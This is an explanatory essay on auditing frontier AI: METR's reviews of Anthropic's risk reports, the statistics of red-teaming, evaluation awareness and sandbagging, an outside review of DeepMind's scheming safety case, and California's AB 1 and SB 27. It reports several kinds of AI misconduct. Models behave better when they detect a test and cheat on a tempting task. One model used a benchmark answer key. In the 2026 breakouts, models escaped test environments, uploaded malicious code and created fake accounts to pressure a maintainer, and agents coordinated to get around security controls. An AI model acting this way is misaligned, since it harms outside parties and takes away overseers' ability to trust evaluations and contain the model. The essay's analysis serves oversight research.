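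METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

A year later METR examined a longer and more ambitious argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and rated it "low", up from "very low" in February. The argument covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims and evidence under each. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment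 was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

METR published its response on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

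Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought much less of its argument, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims.

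A model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it is unable to, because it is not inclined to, or because someone would stop it. Inability is easier to observe than the other two, because testers can set a model hard tasks and watch it fail. Evidence about inclination is hard to trust, since a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well while being tested. Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

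Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report further weakened the case for the safeguards. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating did not change, but someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, which was one of the main reasons for the rating.

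A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for long. A month after the review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. Those abilities probably overlap with the ones needed for sabotage, though they aren't the same. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

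The review doesn't fit the assurance scale neatly either. Reading an unredacted internal safety argument is AAL-2 work, but the reviewers had only one document and no new tests or interviews. They had to take much of Anthropic's evidence on trust, which puts the review at AAL-1 at best. Still, they answered two questions that the Illinois audit leaves out, concluding that the company's case was not good enough but that the models were not dangerous. A pass or fail result would have hidden one of those conclusions.

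METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May 2026 on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a small error of a kind that people easily miss when checking their own work.

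Preparing for an outside review can also turn up problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search had missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR and found a fourth incident in it.

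### Whether audits have reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. METR carried out a pilot at roughly that time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but METR reports that they had no editorial control.

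Because the pilot looked inside the companies, it avoided the mistake of judging them by their public products. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Still, the pilot covered only one month and one kind of risk. It went beyond AAL-1 more in breadth than in depth, since AAL-1 auditors should already be able to read chains of thought.

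On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Three weeks later METR published a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, along with a review of the matching section of the company's August risk report. The reviewers had the private version of that report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

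Here too, the private version revealed more. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI sped up its researchers' work by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two and that it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to double the company thought the speed-up was.

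Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its deeper access for this assessment made its opinion better informed, but the public saw less of the supporting evidence than in the spring pilot, when the companies withheld almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

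The forecast for AAL-2 was therefore about right on access, though a few months optimistic. But the autumn work seems to have been quicker than the months an AAL-2 audit should take, and it covered only one risk at one company. The redactions suggest that nobody has solved the problem of trade secrets. None of these METR projects assessed whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, the first route to catastrophe listed in the state laws. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but an AAL-2 audit of weapons risk would have to examine the company's safeguards and decisions as well as its models.

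AAL-3 could arrive in early 2027 at the earliest. It would require auditors who stay for years, can examine anything, and are paid by someone other than the company, as well as an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Employee-like access is a step toward AAL-3, but companies grant it voluntarily. The critic SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside the largest developers by law.

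## Why tests before release cannot prove that a model is safe

One clear demonstration can show that a model is dangerous. But if a tester tries for weeks to get a model to do something dangerous and fails, the model may lack the ability or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Tests before release can therefore provide evidence that a model is safe, but cannot prove it. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of tests and partly on how closely they resemble what people later do with the model.

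### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose Dunmore AI, the invented company, pays people to attack the filters on its new model, and the filters hold every time. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three for working out what this shows. Let p be the chance that the filters fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filters hold n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean record very unlikely, so Dunmore can rule out large values of p. By convention, it rules out any value that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value right at that limit, where

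(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The true rate might be zero, but Dunmore can't exclude one in 1,000, and at that rate a million attempts by the public would succeed about 1,000 times. Each success would produce one dangerous answer, though building a weapon would take much more than that. Dunmore would need three million clean attempts to lower the bound to one in a million.

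Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume that the attempts are independent and typical of real misuse. Testers on one team tend to think of similar attacks, so the last thousand attempts may add little to the first hundred. Criminals look for a request that works and may post it online when they find one. If that request defeats the filters every time and no tester thought of it, the failure rate for anyone who uses it is 100%.

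### What a pass is worth

A second invented example shows how passing an audit should change someone's opinion of a model. Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that an audit passes 95% of the safe ones. The table shows the results of a good audit and a poor audit for 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Audit catches 80% of dangerous models | Audit catches 40% of dangerous models |
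|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Safe models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 20 in 875, about 2.3% | 60 in 915, about 6.6% |

The good audit is well worth having, since a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 2.3%. A pass from the poor audit lowers it by only about a third. An audit that caught just 5% of dangerous models would pass safe and dangerous models at the same rate, so its result would be no evidence of whether a model is safe.

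Nobody knows the real figures. The catch rate is especially hard to measure because it depends on how many dangerous models passed, and nobody has identified those. A governor reading two clean reports could not easily tell which came from the good audit. But researchers know quite a lot about what makes an audit miss things.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

The simplest reason is weak elicitation, which means that testers didn't get the model to show its full ability. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) gave AI agents 20 problems from the real records of drug and genomics laboratories. The agents saw the results available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. But a one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. A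 safety tester who relied on the first score would have wrongly concluded that they lacked it.

People using a model can also fall short of its ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, yet the models often did better on their own than the novices did with their help. More skilled users might come closer to what the models can do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

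An auditor can reduce this problem by hiring better testers and giving them more time. Knowing when to stop is much harder, because the auditor can't tell from a low score whether the model can do no better or the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

### Models that recognize a test

Testers also have to worry about evaluation awareness, which means that a model detects signs that it is being tested, and that those signs may change its behavior. The term doesn't imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers the recent evidence. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. This recognition appears less often in the text that models write. In one alignment test, it appeared in roughly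 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behavior, and some experiments suggest that it does. A model acted covertly more often when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. In November 2026, the blogger peralice ran a simpler experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in 7% after peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

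Anthropic's own tests also found that test recognition had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit results for any distortion.

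Other evidence is less alarming. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests of models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Recognizing a test may not have caused the difference, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers "probably" wanted it to complete a hazardous pouring task, and did so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites an experiment in which openly available models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

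Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences. Recognizing a test can also raise a model's ability score, as when Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. For an auditor deciding whether to approve a release, though, the worst case is a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

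Repeating the same kind of test won't reveal that a model behaves safely only when it seems to be tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. The first refuses every dangerous request when the setting looks like a test and none when it looks like ordinary use. The second refuses half of all dangerous requests in either setting. If an auditor mixes the two settings equally and reports an average, both models score 50%, however many times the auditor repeats the test. An auditor who used only test-like settings would give the first model a perfect score.

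The paper also gives an example with made-up numbers. A model schemes (covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend) in 5% of test runs, below the 10% limit, so it appears to pass. But other experiments show that test conditions lower its scheming rate by 20 percentage points, so its real rate would be about 25%, well over the limit.

The remedy is to run the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and report any difference in the model's behavior. This is practical for coding or office tasks but may be impossible for a test with no ordinary counterpart, such as an elaborate scenario written by a team of attackers.

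### Failing on purpose

A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. To the tester, its wrong answers would look the same as those of a model that lacks the abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured help to participants in a biology trial had fallen, though the model may simply have been less helpful.

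That leaves an auditor with a suspicion but no proof. Someone with access to the model's weights can investigate further, for example by briefly retraining the model on similar problems to see whether its score rises more than so little training should explain. But a jump in the score would be much more informative than the absence of one, so this test, too, is better at finding danger than at ruling it out.

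### Tools and safeguards after release

Even a perfect test can measure a model only with the tools that exist at the time. Programmers later build software around the model that searches databases, runs calculations or breaks a job into steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such tools can make a system more capable than the bare model, and can elicit help that the bare model would refuse to give. One of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial of AI help, writing for METR (2026), notes that outsiders may take months to develop these tools. An auditor can partly allow for this by testing with the best tools available and leaving a safety margin, but has to guess how large that margin should be.

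Safeguards have become more important as models have become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach the higher threshold of replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 to the public because it has filters that block such help. Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, went only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

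Anthropic no longer claims that these models are unable to help with known weapons, so its case for releasing them rests on its safeguards. Testers therefore have to find out whether anyone can get past the filters. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards in the most serious way. By the logic of the rule of three, the value of that statement depends on how many people tried, how different their attempts were and how hard they worked. The statement also can't cover a filter that someone forgets to turn on, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

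### What 153 novices could do with AI

Most tests of weapons-related ability ask a model questions, but an uplift trial gives people a model and measures how much better they do than people without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial yet in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

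Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

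This is partly good news. Forecasters and biology experts had expected AI to help much more, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. But because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It therefore can't show that AI had no effect, though it does suggest that models from mid-2025 didn't make novices several times more successful at an average task.

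Those models are now out of date. In November 2026 the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which used the participants' notebooks and chat records from one task to analyze why the AI group had failed. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 ended up with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice at a stage that required no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

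The 41% figure is a best case, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, the reanalysis weakens a reassuring explanation of the original result, that beginners fail because chatbots cannot teach hands-on skills. SecureBio scientists, including Mak, had disputed that explanation in October. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, better advice could matter a good deal.

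A repeat with current models would help settle this, but newer trials have been less ambitious. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, with help from either Reflection's model Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the results weren't statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Earlier laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten.

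None of these trials measures the risk of mass death. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, join the steps together and then do much more. Better results in the laboratory might therefore raise the danger only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given such a result. Their estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but a doubled chance of a pandemic would be very serious even if the original chance was small.

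Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, all involving scientists, in which people used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Experts need less help than novices to become dangerous. Trials of experts are also harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define on a new problem than on a known procedure.

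### When inability is good evidence

Supporters of audits can fairly reply that audits don't need to prove safety to be worthwhile. Regulators accept uncertainty in other fields, and the difference between 10% and 2.3% in the invented example would justify a lot of effort. Some negative results are also strong evidence. If experts spend six weeks helping Dunmore's model with a weapons task, with its filters off and the best tools available, and it still can't get through the early stages, an amateur using the ordinary product is very unlikely to do better.

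Vishwarupe and colleagues' analysis supports this argument. A test score can serve as an upper limit on danger in ordinary use if the test brings out more of the dangerous behavior than ordinary use would. How far the model falls short also matters, because a model that narrowly fails a dangerous task might succeed with a better prompt or newer tools, while one that fails every early step probably won't. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, remains a worry, but less so if the model also does badly on harmless tasks that require the same skills, since it has no obvious reason to hold back on those.

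Companies relied on this kind of evidence for years. As the trial researcher explains for METR, they could point to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. That argument largely no longer works for the leading models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that they score around 52% on a test of practical virology, against about 22% for experts. It also quotes the conclusion that, for a 2026 model, ruling out Anthropic's higher weapons threshold had become "less clear".

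In other areas, a model's inability to do something dangerous is still some evidence that it is safe. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined an early version and judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But METR said it was uncertain, and it based its judgment on access through Anthropic's ordinary programming interface and on information from the company. An auditor could have reached the same conclusion about a 2023 model with near certainty. Evidence of inability is therefore most useful for clearing weaker models quickly, so that auditors can spend their time on models near a threshold.

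For those stronger models, supporters would rely on a safety case, which combines tests with evidence about safeguards, monitoring and the company itself. Combining evidence can reduce the risk considerably, but it helps much less if all the evidence can fail for the same reason. Suppose the hypothetical audit that catches 80% of dangerous models is followed by an equally good, fully independent check. Only four of the 100 dangerous models would pass both, and a model that passed both would have about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But if both checks miss the same 20 models, perhaps because those models can detect that they are being tested, the second check adds almost nothing.

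### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this approach in a published safety case, where it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It first claimed that a model would need two abilities to do such harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and situational awareness, which is a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests. If both claims are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model has good aims, which would be much harder.

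Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the case as unusually explicit but identify serious weaknesses in both steps.

They disputed the first step with examples of people who caused great damage without hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost billions of dollars. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Each company had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed. An AI model with similar access might also cause great damage without stealth.

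These examples are imperfect because both were accidents, people noticed them quickly, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a mark of severe harm. DeepMind could answer that it meant slower, more deliberate sabotage. But it would then have to narrow its conclusion, because the case is meant to rule out severe harm by scheming in general and doesn't define how much harm is severe.

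For the second step, Barrett and colleagues asked how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. Its tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and its stealth tests overlapped, so they gave less independent evidence than their number suggested. It was also unclear what the case covered. DeepMind applied it to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and didn't say whether the model would have extra tools or a long-term memory.

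The review also had limitations. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's optimism. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had documents that answered some of their objections, and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They also didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It may well have been too weak to do what DeepMind feared. METR similarly thought that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, even though the argument for that was poor.

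Still, the review is good evidence that outsiders can learn more from a safety case than from a test score alone. Because DeepMind had set out its reasoning, they could find the exact claims that needed more support. But the safety case wasn't strong, because most of its evidence came from tests of the same general kind. Barrett and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's behavior can't, on their own, justify a decision with such high stakes. They also want evidence about how the company builds and supervises its systems, as in aviation and nuclear power, where testing the product is never enough by itself.

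This one round of review took about four months of full-time work for one person, and the reviewers say they don't know how much faster it could be done. The researcher writing for METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

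## When the check happens: before release, before internal use or continuously

The gap between finishing a model and releasing it is short, which leaves little time for an outside audit. It also comes quite late in the model's life. Suppose Dunmore AI, the invented company, starts training a model in January. By February it has saved several partly trained copies. In March the security team tests one of them on hacking tasks. In April Dunmore's programmers start using the model every day, and in May its researchers use it to design experiments for the next one. Dunmore releases the model to customers in June, changes its filters in July, connects it to a web browser in August and retrains it in September.

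A law could require an outside check at almost any point in that year. It could also require one audit a year regardless of Dunmore's schedule, as Illinois does.

### Four timings compared

| Timing | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Delay for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Weak management, poor records, broken promises | Brief faults; models released since the last visit | None |
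| At each public release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version customers will get | Events inside the company beforehand; changes afterwards | Days to months, if the release has to wait |
| Before internal use | Dangerous abilities and poor containment, before staff connect the model to real systems | Theft or accidents during training and testing; later changes | Days to weeks before staff can use the model |
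| Continuous | Accidents, wrong settings and unannounced changes | Whether the company's plan is any good; behavior the monitors aren't built to notice | Little, unless someone orders a halt |

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as whether the head of safety can really stop a launch, but it is poor at catching brief faults. If an auditor sees only conditions on the day of the visit, the chance of catching a fault that lasts *d* days is *d*/365. That is about 2% for a fault that lasts a week and about 92% for one that lasts eleven months, like the gap in Anthropic's filters for its contractors. Good records improve these odds because an auditor can find a fault that has already ended, but by then the harm may have happened. A permanent fault that starts on a random date will run for six months on average before the next yearly visit.

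Models also change more often than the audits take place. The British government was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 by early November.

Auditing each release covers new versions, but the findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the company adjusts the model, the software around it changes and people find new uses for it. People would learn little from Dunmore's June audit about the product customers were using in August, which had a web browser.

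Continuous checking avoids this problem, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose Dunmore's agents run a million sessions a week and ten of those are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will raise about 1,009 alarms. Staff would have to read about 112 alarms for every real one. A tired team may start dismissing alarms without reading them, and an outside auditor could detect this by asking how many the team closed unread.

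### Before the public sees a model

An audit just before public release can be timely for a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen, because the danger mostly starts when outsiders can use it. A model that acts on its own could do harm earlier, since the company's staff are the first to give it passwords, computer code and a connection to other machines. It could misuse them months before the release audit.

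Thieves could also steal the weights as soon as Dunmore's computers save the first copy. Even a check before internal use would come too late to prevent a theft in February. Only good security during training would help, and an auditor would have to examine it before the training run began.

AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor by writing the training code or choosing the training data, and Dunmore might not find the flaw until both models had it. Legislators also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each model designs the next without human input and people lose track of what is happening.

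A company might never release its strongest model. If the law required audits only at release, the company could use that model internally for years without one, and a very strict audit would give it a reason not to release the model.

California's SB 53 already has large developers report to the state on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But developers assess these risks themselves, and their staff could use a new model for most of a quarter before the state heard about it.

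It is hard to say when internal use begins, because Dunmore can't find out what its model does without running it, and testing is a kind of use. A sensible rule would allow use in steps, first in a sealed test environment, then by a few supervised staff, and only then on the company's real systems. The auditor's most important job might be to confirm, before the first step, that the test environment is secure.

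### The breakouts of 2026

This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom had already raised the matter in September. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols, "at times independently and at times collectively".

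Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to its alignment assessment, testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

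A yearly audit might have found these break-ins in old records, as Anthropic eventually did. A release audit wouldn't normally examine the network settings of a test environment. An inspector who visited before the tests began could have checked in a minute or so whether an outside website would open from inside the environment, but this would have revealed the error only if it was already there. Continuous monitoring was the best chance of catching an error that appeared later, because software can easily detect an unexpected outgoing connection. Anthropic's staff searched the transcripts only afterwards, but a monitor reading them as they came in could have stopped a break-in partway through.

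The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had a different kind of accident in July, which it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

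The model had internet access for this test and its cyber safeguards were off, so a check for stray connections would not have helped. Testers could have seen its tendency to attack by first trying a similar scenario on a closed network, since the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. A supervisor watching live would also have had time to intervene, because creating fake accounts takes several steps. A law that puts duties only on developers might not cover this case, since a government body was running the test.

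The largest case was the attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Goli Mahdavi, a technology lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, claiming the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing.

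If Bonta is right, OpenAI lacked continuous monitoring and somebody ready to stop the agents. A check before internal use could also have helped, but only if the testers had tried the agents in large groups, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when hundreds of copies can share what they find. A release audit would have done little to prevent an attack that took place during testing.

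Each of these accidents happened during a test of a model, and the British one happened during an outside safety check of the kind that supporters of a mandate want. A law that requires many more tests of hacking ability will create more chances for a model to break out, unless it also requires someone to inspect the test environment beforehand and monitor the test.

### What California's AB 1 would do

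Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on December 7, 2026. Three weeks earlier, a report from Newsom's administration had recommended independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Mowshowitz says the bill puts the report's recommendations into effect and sometimes goes further.

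AB 1 would lower SB 53's computing threshold tenfold and change the test for a large developer. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, the heaviest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, rather than to those with more than $500 million in revenue. This matters for internal use because a company that builds a very powerful model but sells nothing has no revenue. SB 53 would never count such a company as large, but AB 1 would because of its spending.

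Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and again before release. Catastrophic risk would now include recursive self-improvement. Large developers would also have to let evaluators assigned by the state work inside the company. This is the closest any of the state bills comes to a continuous outside check.

To catch something like the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators would need access to unreleased models and live activity logs, and the freedom to contact the state without asking the company first. Anthropic can withdraw the access it gave METR's team, but if state law guaranteed access, evaluators could challenge a company with less risk of losing it.

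Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour to tell an authority. Bauer-Kahan also wants the definition of an incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control cases, which SB 53 may not cover. Fast reporting helps only after someone notices the incident, and Anthropic did not notice its fourth until August.

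The state's strongest power would be the emergency order. According to Newsweek, the California Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

AB 1 does not appear to require an evaluator's approval before release. As Bauer-Kahan and Newsweek describe it, the developer assesses the model, the evaluators oversee the developer, and the state can intervene. Under AB 1, Dunmore could release a model while the evaluator was still undecided, unless the state acted in time. An approval requirement would keep the model off the market until the evaluator approved it.

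According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the state could use emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. If the final law allows orders only for those purposes, an evaluator who thought Dunmore's biology tests were too weak could complain but could not get the release suspended on that ground. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that under the bill "we will ensure these models are safe", which promises too much because the developer would still do the main assessment. The more modest claim that outsiders would be present at every stage is fair.

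A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, goes further on internal use. Developers would publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit computing power for frontier research, set a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay or limit the use of new models to automate AI research. This last power would restrict a model's use inside the company, which AB 1 would do only by emergency order. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but calls SB 27 "a lot more aggressive" and expects some very good objections to it.

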